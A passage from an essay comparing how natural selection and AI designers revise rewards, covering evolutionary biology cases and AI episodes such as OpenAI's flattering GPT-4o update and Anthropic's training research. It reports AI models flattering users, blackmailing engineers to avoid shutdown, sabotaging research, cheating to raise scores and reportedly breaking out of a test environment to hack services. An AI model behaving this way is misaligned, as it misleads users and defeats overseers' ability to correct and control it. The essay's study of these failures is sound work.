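| **Boat-racing program** | Misspecification, which led to reward hacking | No genes | An unfinished race | None in terms of its reward |

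Reward hacking frustrates a designer, so the term fits poorly when people drink diet cola. They get the sweetness without the energy it used to indicate, which resembles the boat's circling, but the only people with any wishes here are the drinker and the company that sells the cola, and they may both be satisfied. For the hungry walker, the same drink is a poor choice. Its effect on the genes also depends on whether the drinker needs the energy.

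Contraception shows most clearly the difference between what an agent wants and what spreads its genes. A couple who want no children and have none have not failed at anything they were trying to do. Contraception can also reduce the spread of genes less than it appears to, because parents who space out births may raise more of their children to adulthood. Sotala questions whether contraception departs from what selection favoured. He argues that the desire for sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, that selection also favoured caring about children and many other things, and that people still weigh these desires against each other. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

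Sotala's point is a good correction to the idea that people used to have children only as a side effect of sex. He also says that people limited their families before modern contraception, mainly by killing or neglecting infants. This is a weak comparison with contraception, because a woman who loses an infant has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Contraception makes it far easier to have sex without reproducing, so "mismatch" still fits the reward of sex, even if people's desires as a whole have changed little.

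Opioid addiction usually harms both the agent and the spread of the agent's genes. The body makes its own opioids, which help to relieve pain and produce pleasure. Drugs such as heroin act on the same receptors far more strongly, and without the events that normally trigger the body's own opioids. "Mismatch" applies because purified opioids and syringes are recent. Repeated use also changes the brain, so that people need more of the drug and feel ill without it. This could be called a malfunction, or the brain may be adjusting to a strong signal in the way that selection favoured, in which case it is working normally in response to an abnormal input. Either way, many people with an addiction want to stop, so the behaviour fails by their own standards, whatever it does for their genes. The name also depends on the use, since the same drugs help patients after surgery.

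A needless fear can have any of three names. Someone who jumps away from a stick that looks like a snake has had a false alarm. If they live in a city with no snakes, the alarm is also mismatched to its surroundings, because the probability of a snake, p, has fallen almost to zero and the tendency to jump hasn't. If they have several panic attacks a day with no trigger, the alarm may be faulty. An observer couldn't tell which of these it was from seeing one frightened person.

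The names matter because they suggest different remedies. A malfunction calls for a repair, but preventing false alarms could make an animal miss real dangers. In a mismatch, changing the surroundings may work as well as changing the reward. For the boat, the obvious remedy is to reward what Clark and Amodei wanted, though this assumes they knew what they wanted.

### How definite a designer's intention is

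Clark and Amodei wanted the boat to finish the race, so they knew that circling in flames was not what they wanted. But suppose the boat had finished first by ramming all its rivals. Someone who had never considered ramming might have no settled view about it. The game's developers, who wrote the scoring, could have a different view, since they may have been happy for players to chase points. Clark and Amodei became authors of the program's reward by adopting that score for their own purpose, and the circling is a failure because it doesn't serve that purpose.

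In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett argues that only purposes of this kind can determine what counts as an error. He discusses a vending machine that rejects fake coins. Which rejections are errors depends on what the machine's users want it for, not on anything inside it. Suppose a machine built for American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks there, accepting that coin becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, though the mechanism hasn't changed.

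Dennett sees only differences of degree between natural selection and an engineer, and he doesn't think human purposes are a firmer foundation than natural ones. Some engineers are dull and stick to habit, and even brilliant ones only approximate an ideal agent that always responds to reasons. Nanay (2006) quotes him as holding that our ability to mean things derives from natural selection, just as a robot's derives from us. If so, Fodor's grandmother is in a weaker position than Fodor supposes. She may want a good price for her zinnias without ever having asked herself whether she would sell the whole crop to a neighbour she dislikes. Her mind contains no answer to that question, just as the frog's history contains no complete answer about flies and specks.

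Natural selection and human designers still differ. The grandmother can decide about the neighbour's offer before he makes it, and her intention then covers the case. Dennett may well be right that such foresight comes in degrees, but the difference is large enough that "misspecified" is informative about her choices but misleading when applied to a frog.

His argument does show that the premise about specifications also restricts what we can say about designers. If a team's only idea of a good answer is whatever its raters prefer, and they prefer flattery, then a chatbot that learns to flatter has done nothing wrong by the team's own standard. If the team's members are still dismayed, they may have wanted honest answers all along and used the raters' choices as a proxy, in which case the reward was misspecified from the start. Or they may have had no view about flattery until they saw some,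 in which case they have discovered or formed a new intention, and the old reward departs from it only in retrospect.

These cases can be hard to tell apart, even for the people involved, because people who dislike a result easily come to believe they always intended something else. It helps to record the intention before training. If the team had written down that the chatbot should correct users who are wrong, anyone could compare the reward with that sentence and find the gap. Without such a record, the most accurate description may be that the reward matched everything the team had thought to want but still led to bad answers for users.

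## How natural selection revises a reward

German cockroaches eat almost anything but prefer sweet food, so makers of insecticide baits mixed their poison with sugars such as glucose. In some places the cockroaches stopped eating the baits because glucose had changed from a primary reward to a punisher. In these populations, according to *Enormous expansion of the chemosensory gene repertoire in the omnivorous German cockroach*, glucose stimulates the nerve cells that detect bitter substances.

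The dislike of glucose could spread without any cockroach changing its tastes. Either before or soon after the baits arrived, a few cockroaches had a heritable difference that made glucose taste bitter. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* describes how cockroaches taste food with their antennae and several mouthparts before swallowing it. These few could therefore reject the bait in time. The others ate it, and many died before breeding. The survivors' offspring inherited the dislike of glucose, and each new round of bait made it more common.

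George Price found a formula for the size of each such step. Borgstede, in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, gives its simplest form:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Suppose that a third of the cockroaches in a kitchen score 0 for liking glucose, a third score 1 and a third score 2, and that they leave 3, 2 and 1 offspring respectively. The average liking is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the three groups have relative fitnesses of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The covariance is the average product of the deviations from these averages:

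[(−1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0) + (1 × −0.5)] ÷ 3 = −1/3

The average liking therefore falls from 1 to about 0.67 in one generation, assuming that offspring inherit their parents' liking exactly. If they inherit only half of each parent's departure from the average, it falls half as much. It doesn't fall at all if the differences in liking aren't heritable or don't affect the number of offspring.

### What limits the process

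Natural selection changes the average reward in a population without changing the reward any individual inherited. The average liking for glucose among cockroaches could fall only after cockroaches that liked it had died or bred less. A cockroach that survived a small dose might learn to avoid that bait, but its offspring would still inherit its inborn liking for glucose.

Chance can also outweigh a small advantage. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it disappears, usually because its first few carriers happen not to pass it on. Chance matters more in a small population. As a rule of thumb, an advantage much smaller than 1 ÷ 2N has hardly any effect among N breeding adults. With 50 adults, that threshold is 1%, so a variant with a 0.1% advantage would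 spread or vanish almost entirely by luck.

A third difficulty is that one gene can affect many traits. Male cockroaches secrete maltose and related sugars, which attract females. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*, these secretions repel females with the aversion to glucose, so the change that saved them from the bait also interfered with their mating. Young cockroaches feed on adult droppings, which contain glucose and sometimes poison, and those with the aversion avoid both. Selection acts on the sum of such effects. The aversion spread despite the harm to mating, and the males' mixture of sugars has since changed, restoring their success with females.

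### Cats and hummingbirds

An animal may lose interest in a food because its senses no longer detect it, or because detecting it is no longer rewarding. Cats, for example, have lost their sensor for sugar. They can't tell sugar water from plain water, and *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that recordings from a taste nerve show no response to sugar.

Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, looked for the cause in two genes. In most mammals, each gene codes for one half of the sweet receptor, which needs both halves to work. One of the cat's genes looked normal, and the team found its products in the taste buds. The other was missing 247 letters of DNA. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and 247 isn't a multiple of 3, so they misread everything after the gap until a false stop signal cuts the protein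 short. The team found no sign that cats use this gene. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same gap.

The damaged gene has since gained other faults. At one point in the gene, two of the six cats had a stop signal in both copies, one had it in a single copy and three didn't have it. We would expect this if selection no longer acts on the gene, since a further fault in a broken gene does no more harm. The study doesn't show whether a cat's brain would still treat sweetness as a reward if a taste signal reached it.

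Li and colleagues couldn't determine whether the ancestors of cats lost the receptor before or after they stopped eating plants. If the diet changed first, the receptor was already useless when it was lost. If the receptor was lost first, its loss may have helped turn cats into strict meat-eaters. *A Matter of Taste* reports that several lineages of carnivores lost the same gene independently, which suggests that a meat diet makes the loss more likely. But the gene is intact in ferrets and Canadian otters, which also live on meat. Evidently a sensor can survive after its most obvious use is gone, though it may have other uses.

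Hummingbirds regained a response to sugar through their savoury receptor, which normally detects amino acids, the building blocks of protein. In *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014) tested the savoury receptors of three birds in cultured cells. The receptors of chickens and of swifts, the closest living relatives of hummingbirds, responded to amino acids but not to sugar at any concentration. The hummingbird receptor responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose.

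The team then replaced the part of one hummingbird protein that binds food molecules with the chicken's version, and the receptor stopped responding to sugar. Restoring 19 of the hummingbird's amino acids in that part brought the response back, but restoring smaller sets of them did not.

A change with so many parts could have happened gradually. In *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, Cockburn, Ko and colleagues (2022) inferred ancestral receptors from those of living species, then built and tested them. The receptor of the common ancestor of swifts and hummingbirds responded only to amino acids. By the time of the common ancestor of all living hummingbirds, at least 22 million years ago, the receptor responded strongly to both amino acids and sugars. The response to amino acids weakened later, in some lineages more than others, so hummingbirds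 didn't have to lose their taste for amino acids to gain one for sugar.

The hummingbirds' drinking preferences matched their receptor's responses. Wild hummingbirds took long drinks of erythritol, which activates the receptor but gives them no energy. They strongly preferred sucrose to aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but doesn't activate the hummingbird receptor. In Baldwin and colleagues' tests with captive birds, a bird that tried plain water gave up after three or four licks, in about a quarter of a second. That is too fast for digestion to have influenced the choice.

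Cockburn and colleagues found that strong solutions of certain amino acids also led wild hummingbirds to take long drinks. They suggest that sugars and amino acids may give these birds a single pleasant taste. If so, selection may have changed only what triggers the signal, while the brain kept treating the signal as good. The same could be true of the cockroaches. Their bitter-sensing cells may have begun to produce a receptor for glucose, or one of their bitter receptors may have changed to respond to glucose. In either case, bitterness would be as unpleasant as before. Selection can thus reverse the value of a food without altering how the brain responds to any taste.

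### Mice bred for running

In 1993 Theodore Garland's group began an experiment that may have changed how rewarding wheel running itself is. Rodents find it rewarding. *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running* cites experiments in which rodents learned to press levers to reach a wheel, so running meets Rolls's requirement that an animal will perform arbitrary actions to get a reward.

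*Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers bought 224 mice, let them breed at random for two generations and divided their descendants into eight separate lines of ten breeding pairs each. In four lines, every young mouse gets a wheel for six days, and the male and female in each family that run the most on the last two days become parents. In the other four, the researchers choose parents without regard to running. *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* explains that the first four days don't count because an unfamiliar wheel may frighten some mice.

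After about 22 generations, three of the selected lines had levelled off and were running 2.5 to 3 times as much as the unselected lines. The fourth levelled off a few generations later. The experiment has now passed its hundredth generation.

The selected mice differ in ways that bear on motivation. Hillis and colleagues list changes in the signalling of dopamine, serotonin and the brain's own cannabis-like substances, and in the size and structure of the brain. *Brain region-dependent gene networks associated with selective breeding* reports differences in the activity of dopamine-signalling genes in the striatum, a region important for reward and movement. *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior* reviews studies in which drugs that stimulate one type of dopamine receptor and drugs that block it both reduced running in highly active mice but had no effect on less active ones.

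These findings make it likely that running is worth more to the selected mice, but they don't measure how much more. The mice also have greater endurance, larger hearts and different muscles and bones. A wheel counter records only turns, so breeding from the highest counts favours mice that enjoy running more as well as mice that tire less easily.

The genetic results show that the breeders have little control over how selection increases running. The four selected lines reached similar levels of running through partly different genetic changes. Hillis and colleagues also compared the selected lines with the unselected ones, and at generation 22 they found 258 stretches of DNA that differed consistently between the two groups. At generation 61 a comparable analysis found only 11, and the strongest differences were almost all in new places. Their simulations indicate that chance and sampling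 error can't fully explain this change. The genes behind the behaviour apparently kept changing while the amount of running stayed about the same.

If Garland's group had bred from the least active mice instead, running would presumably have become less attractive to their descendants. The group is therefore an author of whatever reward the mice now have. It chose which trait to breed for and which mice to breed, but it never specified a reward. It has to infer what it produced from the mice's brains, behaviour and responses to drugs.

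### Evolving rewards in a simulation

In a simulation, by contrast, researchers can read the reward directly. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth*, built a flat, walled world in which agents look for food. Each agent learns by trial and error from its own reward function:

reward = food weight × items eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × force of movement

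Both weights start close to 0 and can range from −10 to 10. Eating raises an agent's energy, while moving and just staying alive lower it. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die, though the risk of death rises with age. A child inherits its parent's two weights, with small random changes and occasional large ones, but nothing that its parent learned.

A reward spreads only if its carriers have more surviving descendants than other agents. Nobody scores the agents, unlike in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. Each run lasted about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

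In all five runs of the basic version, almost every agent ended with a positive food weight, usually above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a liking for movement helps newborns, because it gets them exploring before they have eaten anything. The same liking would waste energy in adults that already know how to find food, but an agent's weights can't change as it grows up.

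Changing the conditions changed the outcome:

| Condition | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller world, so food is denser | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear direction |
| Food always near the centre | Little change from the start | Little change from the start |
| Food moves to another corner after every 1,000 items eaten | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

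When food was easy to find, agents did well whatever their weights, so selection had little to act on. When food kept moving, learning mattered more, and the rewards that evolved favoured saving energy.

Another experiment added a food with only a fifth of the normal energy. The weight for normal food became strongly positive as before, but the weight for poor food ended up anywhere from negative to positive. The weight for a poisonous food that drained energy varied in the same way, and in most runs agents evolved a liking for it. Both weights may have had too little effect on survival for selection to stop them from drifting. This explanation is simpler than Kanagawa and Doya's suggestion that a dislike of poor food might help agents concentrate on better food, which wouldn't explain a liking for poison.

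Kanagawa and Doya later added predators, which also learn and evolve, in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025). The prey's reward function gained a weight for seeing a predator nearby and another for seeing other prey. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, something like fear. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding, but they also strongly liked being near one another, and living in groups may have protected them instead. Giving the predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters, led to stronger fear.

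When pits replaced the predators, a liking for the sight of pits evolved in all five runs that the paper reports, even though falling into a pit used up as much energy as ten items of food provided. Food had accumulated around the pits, so agents that approached them ate better, and many could survive a fall or even several. The liking was a trade-off, since it also led to deaths beside the pits.

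One run with large-mouthed predators shows what can happen when harm comes late. Shortly before the end, the predators had high weights for eating and seeing prey. The number of prey then fell suddenly, and the predators died out. Greedier predators had presumably left more young than restrained ones while prey lasted. The process had no mechanism for weighing that short-term gain against the coming collapse.

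### How long an outdated reward can last

In *Predictive regulation and human design* (Sterling, 2018), the neuroscientist Peter Sterling argues that people's resources closely matched their needs for 200,000 years, but that within the past 250 years many people came to have far more than they needed. He connects this change with obesity, type 2 diabetes and addiction, though the essay doesn't test these connections. Sterling acknowledges that many people still live in extreme poverty, and for them a strong appetite may be as useful as ever. For people surrounded by cheap, rich food, it is at least 250 years out of date, because it took shape under conditions that began to disappear then.

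Theory suggests that the reward for eating should weaken when food is plentiful. In Borgstede's model, a little more time on an activity is worth as much to a well-adapted animal as it adds to the animal's expected fitness. Someone who already has plenty to eat gains little or nothing from another meal. Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, simulated foragers whose happiness influenced how far they roamed, and found that letting food add more to happiness helped most where food was scarce.

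But 250 years is only about ten human generations. Suppose that 1% of people carry a gene variant that moderates appetite, and that carriers leave 1% more offspring than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% each generation. After ten generations, about 1.1% of people carry the variant. It would take about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, for half the population to carry it.

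If carriers left twice as many offspring, the same change would take only seven generations. Such a large difference in offspring is why poisoned bait can change an insect's tastes so quickly. According to *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach*, house flies in southern California took only five years to evolve avoidance of baits containing one insecticide. Flies breed within weeks of hatching, and a fly that eats the bait may leave no offspring.

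Even the 1% advantage may be an overestimate for people. Type 2 diabetes often develops after people have had their children, and medicine keeps many of those who have it alive long enough to raise a family. If a strong appetite doesn't change how many descendants people leave, selection won't weaken it.

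## How designers revise a reward

Natural selection could take thousands of years to weaken people's appetite for rich food, if it ever does. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT model that flattered its users, noticed the problem and restored the previous version, all in about five days.

Designers write a reward, train an agent on it, inspect what the agent does, work out what went wrong, rewrite the reward and repeat. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one round of this process in unusual detail.

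### The flattering update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update to its GPT-4o model, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

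Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest correction 0.3 higher than a flattering answer, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher. If the designers add either new signal, the correction still scores 0.1 higher overall. If they add both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and a team that tests the signals separately will miss the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users and released it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk, but none of the tests in the release process measured it.

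The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

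OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal and retrained the model, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

OpenAI could undo the change because it had kept the old model. Unlike natural selection, designers can also pause training to investigate a problem before there is anything to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face and four other services. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold.

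A reward is easiest to correct before release, but only if someone looks for the right fault. After the reversal, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when users' reactions look good.

### Asking what a reward was for

A designer who finds a fault in a reward can ask what it was meant to achieve. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this question into a calculation the agent can do itself. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer intended, taking into account the conditions the designer had in mind.

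In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. The robot then meets lava, which she hadn't considered. Adding a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour where Alice tested it, so we can't tell from her reward whether she minds lava.

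The calculation assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training conditions:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is how good the robot's behaviour in training would be, by the standard of the intended reward, if the robot followed the written one. β measures the designer's skill. If β is 0, the designer picks a reward at random, and if β is large, the designer nearly always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives

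P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intended reward) × P(intended reward)

where the last term is how probable the intention was before the robot saw the written reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice could have written only two rewards. "Avoid grass" sends the robot along the dirt path in training, and "prefer grass" sends it across the lawn. The route she wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β is 2. If she wants the dirt path, she writes "avoid grass" with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. If the robot starts with three equally likely ideas of what she wants, it ends up with these probabilities once it sees "avoid grass":

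| What Alice wants | Before | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grass, and lava is harmless | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| No grass, and lava is ruinous | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot has learned a lot about grass but hasn't learned anything about lava. Suppose a shortcut through the lava gains 1 if lava is harmless and loses 10 if it is ruinous. A robot that takes Alice's reward literally uses the shortcut, because the reward contains no penalty for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst of her plausible intentions, so it goes around. If Alice had tested the robot on ground with lava and kept a reward that sent it straight through, the robot would have inferred by the same calculation that she probably didn't mind.

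In simulations, robots that made this inference entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no category for lava. It still avoided lava when the written reward depended directly on those measurements, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

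Singh and colleagues had explained why a good reward may differ from the goal when the agent is limited, but here the difference comes from the designer's limits. A robot that uses this method to plan for the worst avoids anything unfamiliar, even though it might be a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions. The calculation also assumes that the designer knows the true reward, if only implicitly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it. If a team has never formed a view about flattery, this assumption fails, but the calculation would still assign probabilities to intentions the team doesn't have.

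### How experts rewrite rewards

Booth and colleagues asked participants to write rewards for the hungry-thirsty task. Their results provide some evidence for the assumption that written rewards suit the conditions their designers had in mind. Of the submitted rewards, 83% favoured the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Many participants evidently wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones.

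The researchers had first surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched the participants do the same, with each training at least three agents and talking aloud while an experimenter took notes. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose agents did best could earn another $10. The first 12 participants struggled with the original 6 by 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 by 4 one. The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best behaviour for it in each of the 12 layouts and comparing it with the best behaviour for the plain goal.

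Half of the participants diagnosed a specific error at least once before changing their reward. One realised that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too high because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water. Others made guesses, which Campbell's term "blind variation" describes well. One of them said they would "just assign some arbitrary small value".

Participants also discarded good rewards. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues retested all of these people's rewards with three standard learning algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In an extreme case, agents were free of hunger for about 138,000 of a million steps with the earlier reward and about 1,000 with the submitted one. The submitted reward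 may have looked better during the session, since the researchers did not match the retest to the participant's own choice of algorithm and settings.

A one-hour session with a toy problem is a poor model of a company that spends months on a reward. But the researchers told the participants exactly what the goal was, an advantage such a company lacks. The participants' most common mistake, forgetting that the agent adds up its rewards, was systematic. The 2017 version of inverse reward design doesn't allow for systematic errors, although its creators hoped to add them.

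### Finding the cause

Diagnosis gets harder when a model learns from many rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. No test score dropped, so nothing pointed to a particular change. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had given high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

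The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives figures that show why it was reasonable to suspect this reward. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out at nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI has since removed the faulty reward, but removing it can't by itself rid a model of a habit it has already learned.

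An agent can misbehave even when no reward encouraged it to. The AI company Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Some Claude 4 models did these things. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was largely because the company's training had failed to prevent the behaviour, rather than because it had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Further reinforcement learning also made the behaviour rarer, which would be surprising if the rewards were causing it.

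The obvious remedy was to train the model on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept the answers in which the model behaved well. They then tried other kinds of training data. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Training data | Size in tokens | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
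| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two results look equally good, but the models differed in separate audits, which put them in many other situations. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in the audits. The model that learned from advice did best, although its training data looked much less like the test.

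Kutasov and colleagues argue that the test result was a symptom of a broader problem. A model can learn not to blackmail engineers in stories about shutdowns without learning anything that applies elsewhere. After training on such cases, a low blackmail rate on the test no longer indicates good behaviour in general. Breeders who selected mice for the number of turns they ran on a wheel had a similar difficulty, because the mice also developed bigger hearts.

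The advice seems to have worked because its answers gave reasons that apply to many situations. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, so the subject matter alone achieved little. But the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

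In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the model on example answers instead of rewarding it, though they report similar effects from using the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

Designers can reduce that problem without rewriting the reward. In 2025, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog studied "inoculation prompting", which changes the training instructions to ask for the unwanted behaviour. For example, a coding task might tell the model to write a program that merely passes the tests. Designers hope the model then learns to cheat only when asked. Related work found that this can reduce reward hacking, but designers have trouble predicting which instructions will work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

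### Programs that search for rewards

Designers can also automate the search for a better reward. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which varies small programs at random and keeps the ones that score well. The programs were reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task, scored by the agent's fitness. The evolved reward beat the best of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 candidates, partly because the search wasn't restricted to a fixed list of numbers. Adding irrelevant variables that the rewards could depend on slowed the search only a little.

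In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) revised the reward after each simulated life by calculating how small changes to it would have affected fitness, instead of varying it at random. Their method started from random penalties and, after more than 100 lives, found a reward almost as good as Singh and colleagues' best. This took minutes, whereas Dabney and Barto expected exhaustive or genetic search to take hours.

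Language models made it possible to search through rewards written as computer code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the code for a simulated robot's world, and asked it to write 16 reward functions. The system trained a robot with each one and measured its success. GPT-4 then received the best reward, with a summary of how each part had behaved during training, and wrote 16 new versions. With five rounds from each of five fresh starts, the system could try 400 rewards for each task.

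The resulting rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. Without the summaries, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%, which suggests that diagnosis is useful even to a program that can run hundreds of trials. Some of the best rewards gave high scores where the experts' rewards gave low ones. The system also did better when it started from a human reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suspect that people are good at knowing what a reward should depend on and worse at combining those factors.

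People still supplied the measure of success, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully match what people want. To address this, they had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to improve. The resulting runner was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one Eureka produced alone.

Later systems search for rewards differently. *R^2E* (2026) describes two of them. REvolve uses human feedback and ranks behaviour with a rating system like the one for chess players, while RF-Agent explores possible rewards as branches of a tree. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short stages, because a reward for a whole task tends to be complicated and to need either human feedback or a long search. Training a robot for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation,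 so in *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) evaluate candidates in three stages. They report that their rewards produce better robot navigation than hand-written ones.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how a program, Claude, took over more of the revision cycle for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each, Claude read the literature, proposed a training method (not necessarily a new reward), tried it on another model and tested the result. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Proposals by experienced human researchers closed 20% on average, but the researchers couldn't test and revise theirs.

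A program that improves rewards also tries to raise a score of its own, and it can do so in ways nobody wanted. A monitoring program found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of Claude's work, or 2.4%.

### Divided authorship

Ma and colleagues pass the earlier test of authorship, because Eureka would have kept different rewards under a different measure of success. But GPT-4's tendencies also influenced the result. Unlike mutations, its suggestions drew on what people had written about robots and rewards, which means that many engineers unknowingly contributed a little.

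Authorship is therefore a matter of degree, but a single scale from blind selection to full design would be misleading, because a reward's purpose and its content can come from different sources. With Eureka, people mostly determined what the reward was for, while GPT-4 mostly determined its content. In Niekum's experiment, a person also chose the target, but the variants arose by chance, much as they do in dog breeding. In natural selection, nobody chooses the target or the variants.

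People can lose influence over a reward without noticing. An engineer who reads each proposed reward and would reject a bad one is still one of its authors. If the engineer approves every proposal unread, their preferences have no effect on the reward, and their role is close to that of a typist copying out a rubric. They may still be responsible for the result, since responsibility can come from a duty to check.

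### Market pressure

Competition between companies might also select among rewards. Suppose two companies start with equal numbers of users, and one gives more weight to users' approval in its reward. If that company's user base grows by 30% a year and its rival's by 20%, it will have about 60% of their combined users after five years. The average user will meet more flattery, although neither company has changed its reward and perhaps neither wanted flattery. Price's formula applies here, with growth in users in place of offspring. If companies base new models on their old rewards and copy successful rivals, the rewards also have a kind of inheritance.

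The GPT-4o update is an example of this pressure within one company. OpenAI overrode its expert testers and released the model because the users who tried it responded well. If those users had disliked the model, OpenAI would probably have withheld it. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also part of the reward. By the same test, users helped author what the model learned, though none of them was trying to write a reward.

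However, a few large companies are not much like a population of animals. Their growth depends on price, speed and ability as well as on how pleasant their models are, and a single decision by one of them can outweigh years of gradual pressure. OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, whereas natural selection can't favor something else at the expense of reproductive success. OpenAI's decision may have been partly commercial too, because flattery that pleases people in a short trial can embarrass a company once it becomes widely known. One episode at one company can't establish that markets select rewards. That would require evidence that companies with certain rewards grow faster because of them.

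## Whether human evolution predicts failures of designed reward

Some people who work on AI safety see human evolution as a warning about designed rewards, even though designers can revise a reward within days and natural selection may need thousands of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known current version of this warning in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had raised the underlying puzzle much earlier, in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asked why evolution produced brains that would go on to invent condoms.

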